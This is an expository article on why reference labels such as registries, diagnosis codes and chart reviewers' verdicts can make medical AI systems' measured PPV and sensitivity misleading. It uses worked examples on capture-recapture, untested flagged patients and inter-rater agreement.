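The rules for counting cases excluded many of the 300. The researchers had accepted only patients with stroke as the main diagnosis, and 102 had it as a secondary diagnosis. Another 24 were in the data as transfers from other hospitals. The remaining 174 had no stroke admission in the data.

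To investigate the apparent false positives, the researchers chose two hospitals where the rate was particularly high. A senior neurologist or stroke nurse at each hospital read the patients' records, and another senior neurologist made the final decision.

| | Urban hospital | Non-urban hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent false positives reviewed | 43 | 24 |
| Confirmed strokes among them | 33 | 10 |
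| PPV before and after | 62% → 91% | 66% → 80% |
| Sensitivity before and after | 88% → 92% | 77% → 80% |

Some of the confirmed patients were missing from REGIONS Care because they were never referred to the stroke service, some because they died shortly after admission, and some because they arrived while the nurse who kept the list was on leave. The other 24 patients had been coded incorrectly. They included people with tumors, migraine or confusion that resembled a stroke, and people with an old stroke who had come in for something else.

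The improvement at these two hospitals doesn't apply to the whole country. A hospital can have a high rate of apparent false positives because its clinicians' list is unusually incomplete, so choosing hospitals by that rate tends to select those where an audit will raise the codes' measured PPV most. Counting only the 43 confirmed strokes as additional true positives would raise the national PPV from 77% to about 80%. If the same share of disputed patients nationwide had really had strokes, the PPV would be about 92%. The true figure is probably in between, and Corbin and colleagues conclude only that their original estimate was too low.

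The codes did much worse with repeat strokes. They identified only 9 of the 33 patients who had another stroke within three months according to REGIONS Care, a sensitivity of 27%. They also indicated a repeat stroke in 33 patients for whom REGIONS Care recorded none. REGIONS Care collected these outcomes by telephone interview, and nobody audited the disagreements, so it is unclear which source was wrong more often.

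### Estimating the cases that nobody listed

An audit of disputed patients can't find anyone who is missing from both lists, but capture-recapture can estimate how many such people there are. Biologists developed the method to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked. If a quarter of the new catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

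With two lists of patients, the calculation is

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both.

For the New Zealand study, this gives 1,719 × 1,833 / 1,422, or about 2,216 strokes. The two lists together contain 2,130 different patients, so both would have missed about 86. REGIONS Care captured an estimated 78% of the strokes (1,719 / 2,216), and the codes captured an estimated 83%.

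REGIONS Care's estimated completeness is the same ratio as the codes' measured PPV, 1,422 / 1,833 (the study's 77% differs only because of rounding). The method assumes that everyone on either list is a true case, so it counts every apparent false positive as a patient the clinicians missed. A developer can't use this estimate to show that an incomplete registry explains a system's low PPV, because the calculation already assumes that the system has no false positives.

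False entries can change the answer a great deal. The French review cites a result by Brenner: if only one of the lists contains false entries, the estimated total is too high by a factor of 1 / PPV, where PPV is the true value for that list. Applied to the New Zealand codes, the correction gives

| True PPV of the codes | Estimated total strokes | Completeness of REGIONS Care |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,216 | 78% |
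| 92% | 2,039 | 84% |
| 80% | 1,773 | 97% |

The clinicians' list could therefore be missing a fifth of all patients or almost none, depending on how many of the disputed patients really had strokes. Only a review of their charts can show how many did. Failing to link a patient's records across the two lists also inflates the total, because fewer patients then appear to be on both.

The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a patient on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. In New Zealand, both lists depended on hospital doctors recognizing the stroke, so a patient whose stroke they missed would probably be on neither. Such positive dependence makes the estimated total too low and both lists look more complete than they are. If the lists had missed three times as many patients as the formula estimates, the total would be about 2,390 before any correction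 for false entries. False entries raise the estimate, but there is no reason to expect this to cancel the effect of positive dependence.

Researchers with a third list can check for dependence between the other two. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* used three sources of breast cancer cases: a pathology registry, team meetings about patients, and a screening program. Different pairs of sources gave estimated totals of 766, 814 and 958. A test showed that team meetings and screening, the pair that gave the highest total, overlapped less than independent lists would. Merging those two lists and comparing them with the pathology registry gave an estimate of 803. *Incidence and Geographical Variation of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS) in Southern Germany* reports that estimates of the share of cases missing from a German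 registry for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, ran from 15.8% to 35.7%, depending on the method and sources.

Norway's 98.5% completeness figure also comes from capture-recapture, with pathology reports and death certificates as one source and notifications from clinicians as the other. When the registry learns of a cancer but has no clinical notification, it sends the hospital a reminder, so a case in one source often leads to an entry in the other. This makes the sources positively dependent, and the true completeness is probably somewhat below 98.5%.

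## Labels that require a clinician's confirmation

A registry can omit patients whom doctors have diagnosed. Many studies use labels that miss more patients, because they count someone as a case only after the disease has been investigated and confirmed. Confirmation may require a diagnosis in the record, a positive confirmatory test, or a formal decision by the staff who monitor hospital infections. Everyone else gets a negative label, including people with undiagnosed disease, people who never had the test, and people who will be diagnosed next year.

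Labels that require a clinician's confirmation penalize a system for finding undiagnosed patients, because each one counts as a false positive. In *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment*, trained staff read the charts of 525 older adults in primary care and found dementia or mild cognitive impairment in 45. Diagnosis codes and dementia drugs identified only 60% of the 45, and a quarter of the patients they identified had no impairment according to the charts. A system that agreed perfectly with the chart readers would have a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 75% if it were scored against the codes and drugs.

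### How much the untested patients matter

Suppose that a system flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 already have a recorded diagnosis. Its PPV according to the record is 30%. The hospital then invites the other 700 for a confirmatory test. Of the 400 who attend, 140 (35%) test positive. If the recorded diagnoses and the test results are all correct, the system has found at least 440 cases, and its true PPV depends on the 300 people who stayed away:

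| Assumption about the 300 untested patients | Cases among the 1,000 flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| None has the disease | 440 | 44% |
| They are half as likely to have it as those tested | about 493 | 49% |
| They are as likely to have it as those tested | 545 | 54.5% |
| All have the disease | 740 | 74% |

The record understated the PPV by at least 14 percentage points. But 260 of the flagged people tested negative, so at least 26% of the flags were wrong, even if every untested person had the condition.

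The 54.5% is a natural estimate, but relying on it requires evidence that the people who attend resemble those who don't. It could be too high if people with symptoms are keener to come, or too low if people with dementia or severe heart failure find it harder to come.

### Recalling the patients whom AI has flagged

eRADAR is an algorithm that uses coded health record data to identify people at risk of undiagnosed dementia. Barnes, Karliner and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care*, tested it at Kaiser Permanente Washington and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They selected patients aged 65 or over who had high scores but no dementia diagnosis or dementia drug in their records, and offered some of them an assessment visit. Scored against the record, every one of these flags would be a false positive.

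About 30% of the invited patients attended. Roughly half of those had results consistent with cognitive impairment, mostly mild. The share with possible dementia, which eRADAR is designed to detect, was 17% at Kaiser and 21% at UCSF. These are preliminary screening results, not diagnoses. Without assessments of patients with low eRADAR scores, it is also unclear how many cases the clinics would have found by inviting older people at random.

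Doctors often miss transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle. In *Detecting Transthyretin Cardiac Amyloidosis With Artificial Intelligence*, Jain, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a definitive test to check for it in patients flagged by their model, ATTRACTnet. The model flagged 1,471 patients from electrocardiograms (ECGs), heart ultrasound measurements, demographics and diagnosis codes. After exclusions, 256 were eligible for testing, 50 had the test, and 24 of those (48%) had the disease. Among patients whom doctors had tested in the usual way over the previous year, 15.3% had it.

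The 48% is the yield among patients who were tested, not the model's PPV. The researchers excluded anyone who had already had the test and, according to PACE-CME's *Development, validation, and evaluation of AI model to detect ATTR-CM* (2026), anyone whose notes mentioned that the disease was suspected. Both the patient and the treating doctor then had to agree to testing. *Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis of Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy*, a systematic review, warns against reading this yield as ordinary test accuracy, because most eligible patients were never tested.

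A third trial shows how much the choice of whom to test can affect the result. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, software flagged 629 hospital patients in the intervention group as likely to have a weakly pumping heart. Doctors arranged ultrasound scans for 231 of them, and 79 of those scanned (34.2%) had the condition. In the control group, 248 patients with high-risk scores had scans, and 50 (20.2%) had the condition. Much of the 14-point gap probably comes from which patients the doctors chose to scan, because the same software scored both groups and randomization should have made their high-risk patients similar. The trial report, however, presents the higher figure as a benefit of AI support.

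The same calculation as in the worked example gives very wide ranges for all three trials:

| Condition | Flagged patients tested | Positive among those tested | Possible share among all flagged patients offered or eligible for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible dementia (Kaiser) | 29% | 17% | 5% to 76% |
| Cardiac amyloidosis | 50 of 256 | 48% | 9% to 90% |
| Weakly pumping heart (intervention group) | 231 of 629 | 34% | 13% to 76% |

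The ends of these ranges are not necessarily likely values. A developer who claims a figure near the top needs evidence about the untested patients, and testing them doesn't always improve the system's results.

In *Risk-Guided Screening for Atrial Fibrillation Using Electronic Health Records*, Nadarajah, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent portable ECG recorders to people with no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Participants were asked to make four recordings a day for three weeks. The researchers found atrial fibrillation in 46 of the 1,021 participants their model had classed as high risk (4.5%) and in 5 of the 902 it had classed as low risk (0.6%). The model separated the two groups well, but more than 95% of the high-risk participants had no atrial fibrillation on their recordings. Occasional recordings miss some short episodes, and only about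 11% of the people invited took part. Even so, it would be a serious mistake to assume that most of the flagged participants had undiagnosed atrial fibrillation.

### Hidden cases of a rare blood cancer

Sycz, Dabrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Ensemble Machine Learning Models for the Detection of Primary Myelofibrosis*, looked for this rare blood cancer using routine blood counts and diagnosis codes from ten Polish hospitals. Physicians had confirmed the diagnosis from the records for all 67 cases, and each case had blood counts from before the diagnosis. The 110,000 controls had no related diagnosis code and no mention of myelofibrosis in their notes, but nobody had checked their charts.

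Prevalence in this dataset was 0.061%. The best model found 45.5% of the known cases, with a PPV of 14.7%. The PPV in the hospitals' full population would probably be much lower, because the researchers kept every usable case but only about a tenth of the potential controls with blood counts.

The false positives had blood results much like those of the known cases, so the results section calls them "highly likely to be undiagnosed or mislabeled PMF patients" (PMF is primary myelofibrosis). That doesn't follow, because the model flags people for this resemblance, and the false positives would show it even if none of them had PMF.

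Two panels of physicians then reviewed the records of 150 false positives, and an experienced hematologist settled disagreements:

| Myelofibrosis status after review | Patients |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5 |
| Suspected | 8 |
| Excluded | 46 |
| Unknown, because nobody had tested for it or the records were inadequate | 91 |

These counts come from the study's tables. Its text gives smaller numbers for some categories, but they don't add up to the number of patients reviewed.

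None of the five confirmed patients had a myelofibrosis code. The researchers explain that such patients either received the diagnosis after the data were extracted or had missing or incorrect codes. The reported sensitivity and PPV imply that the model flagged about 207 patients, so counting the five as true positives would raise its PPV from about 15% to about 17%. Also counting all eight suspected cases would raise it to about 21%. The 91 patients of unknown status could include more cases, but the physicians rated 69 of them as low risk.

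Sycz and colleagues accept that hidden cases were a minority of the false positives. They report that most patients whose biopsies ruled out myelofibrosis had a related blood disorder, and they suggest looking for the whole family of disorders instead. That could well be a better target for a future system, but those flags were still false positives in this study, where the target was myelofibrosis.

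### Flags that come before the diagnosis

When a disease develops slowly, a correct flag may come years before diagnosis. *Tracking the Preclinical Progression of Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy Using Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography* compared patients who tested positive for cardiac amyloidosis with those who tested negative. The two groups' AI scores, calculated from earlier ECGs and heart ultrasounds, began to diverge as much as three years before diagnosis. The systematic review of amyloidosis models describes another study in which nearly half of confirmed cases had an earlier positive AI result, a median of 1.9 years before diagnosis. An evaluator who labeled patients by their diagnoses on the day of the flag would count these early detections as false positives.

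Both findings come from patients whom doctors eventually tested. They show that people with the disease often had an early warning, but not how many people with an early warning had the disease. To learn that, an evaluator has to follow all flagged patients forward in time. The evaluator should also set a time limit in advance, because otherwise a flag could count as correct even if the patient developed the disease years later.

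Waiting longer doesn't help with patients who die, move away or never have the test. It can also inflate a system's measured sensitivity if doctors see its flags, because they will test flagged patients more often than others. They will then find more of the undiagnosed cases among flagged patients, while the cases the system missed will tend to stay undiagnosed.

Measured sensitivity can also be too high when all the known cases already have a diagnosis. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* describes algorithms meant to find undiagnosed patients, which the researchers could test only on diagnosed ones. Relevant features are more likely to be in the record once doctors know the diagnosis, which makes diagnosed patients easier to find. The researchers reduced but did not remove this problem by checking which patients the algorithms would have flagged before the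 diagnosis code appeared.

### Codes entered while ruling a disease out

Recorded diagnoses also produce false positive labels. A doctor who suspects liver cancer may order a scan, and someone may enter the code for liver cancer as the reason. The code can remain in the record even if the scan is clear.

The official US guidelines, as quoted in Radiology Coding Alert, prohibit coders from coding an outpatient diagnosis that a doctor has documented as "probable", "suspected" or "rule out". For hospital inpatients, however, coders must record a diagnosis that is still uncertain at discharge "as if it existed", according to the guideline quoted in RACmonitor's *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*. Two patients with the same suspected disease can therefore get different labels if the hospital admitted only one of them.

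*Improving the accuracy and precision of disease identification when utilizing EHR data* tested codes for hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common type of liver cancer, in 1,007 patients who might have had it. When the researchers counted anyone with a single code as a case, chart review showed that 58% of those cases were false. Likely reasons include unconfirmed suspicions and ordinary coding mistakes. If an evaluator used the single code as the reference, even a perfect system would have a measured sensitivity of only 42%.

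A stricter rule worked much better. It required at least ten entries of the liver cancer code, and more entries for liver cancer than for other cancers. Of the patients who met it, 97.4% had the disease. But the reported F score of 0.92 implies that the rule found only about 87% of true cases. Evaluators who adopt it would remove most false labels, but they would also miss about one true case in eight, which would lower measured PPV.

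Another approach is to remove people from the list of cases when later records don't support the diagnosis. Hamm, Marrie and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification bias in chronic disease case ascertainment algorithms*, tried this with health data from Manitoba, Canada. Their algorithms for multiple sclerosis had PPVs between 21% and 60%, so they reapplied them to each new year of data. This corrected only 22% to 33% of the false positives.

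### Formal decisions about hospital infections

US hospitals count certain infections according to definitions from the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), a surveillance program. Specialist staff read the patient's chart and decide whether the case meets the definition. Two studies at Stanford compared language models with these decisions, and in both, most of the disagreements that were explained did not come from label errors.

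Rodriguez-Nava, Egoryan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections*, tested a version of GPT-4 on infections linked to a central line, a tube in a large vein. They chose 20 patients who, according to the surveillance staff, had such an infection and 20 who did not. The staff had the whole chart, but the model received only the blood culture results that had triggered the review and the last two progress notes from the relevant period. It correctly identified 16 of the 20 infections (a sensitivity of 80%) but only 7 of the 20 non-cases (a specificity of 35%).

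In 11 of the 17 disagreements, the model lacked information that was elsewhere in the chart. For example, it attributed to the central line four infections that were present on admission and four others for which cultures from other body sites pointed to a different source. When the researchers supplied the missing facts, the model changed its answer in 10 of the 11 cases. Sensitivity rose to 90% and specificity to 75%.

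A developer can fix this problem, which is not a label error, by giving the model more of the chart. The improved figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers added information only where the model had disagreed with the staff. More information might also have changed some of the model's correct answers.

One of the remaining disagreements was over the definition. The model treated a temperature of 37.8°C with a fast heartbeat as a sign of fever, and so counted a common skin bacterium as the cause of an infection. The surveillance staff, applying the NHSN criteria, did not. Rodriguez-Nava and colleagues consider some of the model's wrong answers clinically reasonable, but these were still errors because the model's task was to apply the NHSN definition.

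In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller model on 5,299 operations. The model searched the notes for signs of a surgical site infection but had no access to laboratory results or scans. It flagged all 146 infections that the surveillance staff had identified, but also 1,576 other patients, so its PPV was 8.48%.

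Miranti and colleagues reviewed 50 randomly chosen false positives and found three recurring mistakes. The model treated harmless fluid collections as infections. It also treated wound discharge as infection, even when the notes described it as bloody or serous (thin and watery). Finally, it flagged patients whose infection was the reason they had come for surgery. The researchers don't report how many of the 50 cases fit each pattern, or whether any patients had a real infection that surveillance had missed, so readers can't calculate a corrected PPV from this sample.

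Surveillance may have missed some infections, because the hospital uses other software to select the charts that staff review. But for the PPV to reach 50%, 715 of the false positives would have to be real infections. Surveillance would then have missed 83% of all infections, and the infection rate would be 16% instead of the recorded 2.8%. Together with the recurring mistakes, this makes it very likely that most of the 1,576 false positives were the model's own errors.

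### When access to diagnosis is unequal

People who see doctors less often, or whose doctors refer them less often, are more likely to have a disease without a recorded diagnosis. This lowers the measured PPV for their group. The gaps in the Swedish cancer register would have the same effect for older patients.

Calling patients in for testing can reproduce the inequality. In the eRADAR trial, attendance was 52% to 74% lower among older patients than younger ones, and among Black and Asian patients than non-Hispanic White ones. At UCSF it was also lower among Spanish speakers. Suppose that half of the flagged patients in every group are impaired, and that 36% of White patients attend but attendance in another group is 60% lower, at 14.4%. An evaluator who treats every unconfirmed case as a false positive will measure a PPV of 18% in White patients and about 7% in the other group, although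 the true PPV is 50% in both.

Leaving out the untested patients would remove the difference in this example, where half of the tested patients in each group are impaired. It would not work if, say, people in one group came in only when their symptoms were severe.

Results from patients who have had the test can also hide inequality. ATTRACTnet performed similarly in Hispanic, Black and White patients in its external test set, but everyone in that set had already had an amyloid scan. PACE-CME notes that doctors have historically underdiagnosed this disease, particularly in Black patients. The similar results therefore don't establish that the model works equally well across these groups in patients whom doctors overlooked.

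Unequal access also does not prove that the labels caused a low score. A model trained on recorded diagnoses learns from patients who were diagnosed, so it may really be worse at recognizing the disease in groups that doctors diagnose less often. An evaluator can separate the two explanations by testing a random sample of flagged patients from each group, if enough of them attend. Getting enough patients to attend may take more than removing the obvious barriers. UCSF offered its visits in Spanish, Mandarin and Cantonese as well as English, and by video or phone as well as in person, but the gaps in attendance remained.

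## Disagreement and error among chart reviewers

Evaluators who distrust a registry or the recorded diagnoses usually turn to chart review. The researchers who audited New Zealand's stroke codes and SCRIBE's lung cancer flags accepted their reviewers' verdicts as the truth. But reviewers make mistakes too, and two careful people can read the same record and disagree.

### From question to label

Suppose that two abstractors, Ann and Ben, have to decide whether a woman's breast cancer came back within five years of surgery. They can part ways at any of five steps:

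| Step | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | Counts a new tumor in the other breast as a recurrence | Counts it as a separate cancer |
| Documents opened | Reads only this hospital's notes | Also opens letters from an outside clinic |
| Search | Stops at a clear scan in year three | Finds a positive biopsy in year four |
| Interpretation | Takes "suspicious for recurrence" as a yes | Takes it as a no, because nobody confirmed it |
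| Data entry | Means yes and clicks yes | Means yes and clicks no |

Searching is hard because records are so long. Dickerson, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*, studied breast cancer patients whose median chart was more than 3,100 pages long. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, asked three junior doctors and a medical student to fill in a research database by hand. A typical patient had about 270 notes, together about as long as a short novel. The reviewers spent a median of 9.4 minutes on each patient, so they can't have read everything. Only 68% of their answers matched the reference, though some of the mismatches may be errors in the reference, since a single clinician had set it.

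Abstracting data from medical records produces far more errors than typing data from a form into a database. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Error rates of data processing methods in clinical research*, reviewed 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. For abstraction, the pooled error rate was 6.57% of fields (95% confidence interval 5.51% to 7.72%), and individual results ranged from 0.7% to 27.8%. For data entry, 0.29% of fields were wrong when one person typed the data and 0.14% when two people typed it independently.

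These figures are old, and Garza and colleagues suspect that researchers with low error rates were more likely to report them. The 6.57% is also a share of fields, such as dates and doses, rather than patients. It doesn't separate missed cases from false positives, so an evaluator can't convert it into a reference sensitivity (*a*) and specificity (*b*).

### Oversight or a different reading

An evaluator can distinguish an oversight from a difference in interpretation by showing each abstractor the passage that the other relied on. An abstractor who missed a biopsy report will probably change her answer when she sees it, and one who clicked the wrong option will correct it at once. But if they disagree about whether a tumor in the other breast counts as a recurrence, rereading the record won't settle it, because the answer depends on how recurrence is defined.

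Even specialists can interpret the same information very differently. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, gave 94 physicians, most of them in intensive care, the same five short case descriptions. In two of the cases, 49% of the physicians diagnosed severe sepsis or septic shock. Overlooked documents cannot explain the disagreement, because everyone had the same few paragraphs. A system's answer on either case would be marked right or wrong depending on which physician supplied the reference label.

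The physicians gave written reasons for 172 of their negative answers, and only one of these reasons showed a misunderstanding of the definition. The rest concerned whether the patient had an infection, whether the organ damage was severe enough, or whether the infection had caused it. Only about one in six of the physicians contacted took part, and the researchers deliberately made the cases realistic rather than clear-cut. 93 of the 94 physicians agreed on the one case written to be unmistakable.

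Many disagreements are less serious. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), two oncologists answered the same questions about each of 100 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. A senior hematologist then settled 143 differences. The two answers were equivalent in 39% of these, and in another 36% one oncologist had made an error that would not change a clinical decision. Only 8% were clinically significant. An evaluator who counts every disagreement will therefore exaggerate how unreliable the reviewers are.

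### Why high agreement does not make labels safe

Researchers often summarize agreement between two reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two reviewers would agree if each gave the same proportion of positive answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

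Suppose that two reviewers read 10,000 charts and that 5% of the patients have the target condition. Each reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and their errors are independent.

| | Second reviewer: positive | Second reviewer: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: positive | 409 | 231 | 640 |
| First reviewer: negative | 231 | 9,129 | 9,360 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

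The two reviewers agree on 9,538 charts, or 95.4%. They would agree on 88.0% by chance (0.064² + 0.936²), so kappa is about 0.61. That falls within the 0.40 to 0.75 range rated fair to good on the scale that Rhee and colleagues used.

The first reviewer mislabeled only 2.4% of the charts, but a perfect system scored against this reviewer alone would still appear to make errors. The system flags all 500 true cases, while the reviewer labeled only 450 of them positive, along with 190 non-cases. Measured sensitivity is therefore 450 / 640 = 70.3%, and measured PPV is 450 / 500 = 90%.

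Agreement is so high in this example because the reviewers agree about thousands of easy negatives. They agree on only 409 of the 871 charts that at least one of them called positive. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) reports a more extreme case from English general practice. Two doctors independently read the records of 2,064 consultations and classified each as no new diagnosis, an accurate new diagnosis, or a missed opportunity to diagnose something. Their kappa was 0.63, higher than in most comparable studies. Yet of the 207 consultations in which at least one doctor saw a missed opportunity, both saw one in only 35.

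Merging the first two groups leaves only the question of whether the doctor missed something. The published counts then give 92% agreement but a kappa of only about 0.25. The 0.63 mostly reflects agreement about whether there was a new diagnosis. Anyone using these reviews to test software that finds missed diagnoses would need the lower kappa.

A single kappa for a whole study can also hide poor agreement on one label. In *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements*, two physicians reviewed how clinicians had responded to alerts. Their kappa was 0.96 for whether the clinician had acted and 0.85 for the type of action, but 0.45 for the reason a clinician had changed nothing.

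Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. When Moll and colleagues asked questions that required several documents, the oncologists agreed 74.6% of the time and had a kappa of 0.60. On simple look-up questions in a second dataset, they agreed 75.0% of the time but had a kappa of 0.34. The researchers attribute the lower value to the large share of negative answers (72.5%), which makes agreement by chance more likely.

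For rare conditions, a small sample of double-read charts may be too small to calculate kappa. In *Development and validation of method for defining conditions*, two liver specialists both read 50 charts, but kappa could not be calculated for 8 of 40 condition definitions because too few patients had the condition. At 5% prevalence, 50 charts contain two or three cases, far too few to show how often reviewers miss one.

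### Oncologists and research coordinators

The choice of reviewer can matter as much as the number of reviewers. Dickerson and colleagues tested language models on the charts of 100 breast cancer patients at Stanford. For most questions, including whether the cancer had recurred, they used one oncologist's answer as the reference. They expected drug treatment to be the hardest part, so a second oncologist abstracted it independently. Research coordinators had also recorded the patients' drug treatment in 2022.

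The researchers compared each pair of lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They did this for individual drugs and for lines of therapy, meaning the successive courses of treatment and the drugs in each.

| Compared with the first oncologist | Drugs | Lines of therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Second oncologist | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Two best language models | 0.91 and 0.90 | 0.77 and 0.73 |
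| Research coordinators | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Jaccard similarity is the same whichever list comes first, so if the coordinators' lists had been the reference, a system that copied the first oncologist exactly would have scored 0.70 on drugs and 0.53 on lines of therapy. This is a realistic danger because many research databases come from coordinators' work. The coordinators did worse as charts got longer, which suggests that they overlooked information. They apparently also confused similar drugs, since treating closely related drugs as the same raised their score on lines of therapy to 0.65.

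The models' lower scores on lines of therapy are harder to attribute to label errors, because the second oncologist reviewed the same charts, was scored against the same reference, and did clearly better. This is a good reason to include a second expert as a comparator. Without one, a developer could attribute the models' lower scores entirely to the difficulty of the task.

Close agreement between the oncologists doesn't prove they were right. They worked from the same written definitions, and the researchers told them to ignore outside records available only through a separate viewer. If a treatment appeared only in those records, both oncologists would have left it out.

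The recurrence labels had no such second reading. The best model agreed with the oncologist on 99% of patients, but nobody measured how often the oncologist was wrong. In a separate group of 97 patients, where experts had recorded 11 recurrences, the researchers traced one disagreement with the models to an expert's error. With so few recurrences, a single wrong label can change measured sensitivity or PPV by several percentage points.

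### When the model was right and the consensus was wrong

Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, used a more careful reference and still found errors in it. The index adds up points for a patient's age and other diseases. Two orthopedic surgeons and a chiropractor separately scored the diagnosis lists of 200 patients at a Zurich hospital, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.87 between pairs, and then agreed on a consensus score for each patient. The three later re-examined every patient for whom the best commercial or best open model's score differed from the consensus.

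| Model and instructions | Discrepancies | Model right | Consensus right | Impossible to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without scoring guidelines | 51 | 17 (33%) | 22 (43%) | 12 (24%) |
| GPT-5 with guidelines | 61 | 10 (16%) | 37 (61%) | 14 (23%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B without guidelines | 55 | 10 (18%) | 27 (49%) | 18 (33%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B with guidelines | 43 | 11 (26%) | 22 (51%) | 10 (23%) |

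Borcard and colleagues write in their discussion that the model was right in roughly a third of the discrepancies, but that is true only of GPT-5 without guidelines. In the other three tests, the share was between 16% and 26%. The consensus was right more often than the model in all four tests.

The first row shows that the consensus was wrong for at least 17 of the 200 patients (8.5%), despite kappas above 0.8. Correcting those labels raises GPT-5's accuracy from 74.5% to 83%. If all 12 undecidable scores also counted as correct, accuracy would be 89%. The other 22 discrepancies, 11% of all patients, were the model's own errors.

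The raters knew which score came from the model and were judging their own earlier work. Borcard and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favored the consensus. But the raters did not re-examine scores on which the model and the consensus agreed, and some of those could also have been wrong.

Reviewers could not decide some cases because the records lacked details that determine the number of points. Some lists mentioned kidney disease without its stage, or diabetes without its treatment or complications, so more reviewers would not have helped.

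### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written definition | Different rules for what counts | Oversights, and borderline cases that the rules don't cover | Expert time and a trial on real charts |
| Training and regular checks | Misunderstandings and careless searching | Mistakes that the trainers share | Practice charts and repeat abstraction |
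| Double review | Reveals errors that only one reviewer makes | Errors that both make | Twice the reading |
| Adjudication | Settles the disagreements | Agreed errors and the adjudicator's own | A senior clinician's time |
| "Uncertain" category | Forced guesses | The missing information | Fewer usable labels |

Writing a definition is the obvious first step when reviewers read the rules differently, and it takes little work compared with reading thousands of charts. But the physicians in the sepsis survey still disagreed, even though most of them were confident that they could apply the official definition. Abstractors need rules for borderline cases, such as how much organ damage is enough, and they usually find out which rules are missing only when they try the definition on real charts.

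The best evidence for training comes from *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2022), which reports on 30 US sites in a study of newborns with opioid withdrawal. The researchers wrote a guideline, trained every abstractor, and had a second person at each site independently repeat a sample of charts throughout the study. At each check, a site had to stop entering data until it passed. The error rate fell by about half a percentage point with each round, and averaged 1.2% of all fields, or 3.0% of the fields that contained data.

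That is well below the pooled 6.57%, but there was no comparison group, so the training may not explain the whole difference. The team also looked for errors only where the two abstractors differed, so it would have missed any wrong value that both had entered. Of the 2,394 discrepancies, 573 were errors by the first abstractor.

Double review is time-consuming. At the 9.4 minutes per patient that Neuse and colleagues measured, 1,000 charts take one reviewer about 157 hours and two reviewers about 313 hours in total. Adjudication adds little when disagreements are rare. In the worked example, the adjudicator would read about 46 of every 1,000 charts, which would take about 7 hours. Some researchers save time by double-reading only part of the sample. In *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, both abstractors read half of the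 charts and only one read each of the rest. This is enough to estimate agreement, but any errors in the charts with a single reader remain.

An "uncertain" category stops reviewers from guessing, but evaluators then have to decide what to do with the uncertain patients. Moll and colleagues let the oncologists abstain and dropped the 31 of 500 questions that had no supportable answer. Dropping them is reasonable for testing how well a system reads clear records, but the score will probably be too high for a hospital that must also act on unclear ones. It is safer to report how many labels were uncertain and calculate the results twice, counting those patients first as cases and then as non-cases.

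### Why consensus leaves shared errors in place

Double review works very well if the reviewers' errors are independent. In the worked example, the two reviewers both miss the same 5 of the 500 cases and both wrongly accept the same 4 or so non-cases. If an adjudicator settled every disagreement correctly, the labels would be almost perfect.

Reviewers who share a guideline, training and documents will often make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of two reviewers still has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, but half of each reviewer's errors have a cause that affects both, such as a missing outside record or a badly written rule.

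| | Independent errors | Half of errors have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Perfect system's measured sensitivity after flawless adjudication | 99.2% | 83.2% |
| Perfect system's measured PPV after flawless adjudication | 99.0% | 94.7% |

The shared errors raise kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 but make the final labels much worse. The adjudicator can't correct these errors because he or she sees only the charts on which the reviewers disagree. A high kappa may therefore mean that the reviewers are accurate, or only that they make the same errors.

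In the English study, discussion increased agreement on missed opportunities from 35 of 207 consultations to 89 of 105. At least 54 of those 89 had first been spotted by only one doctor. Since individual doctors overlooked so many, both very probably overlooked some of the same ones, but they never discussed the 1,857 consultations in which neither had seen a problem. Neuse and colleagues compared the answers on which their independent raters agreed with a separate reference, and only 81% matched. In the rest, either the raters had made the same mistake or the reference was wrong.

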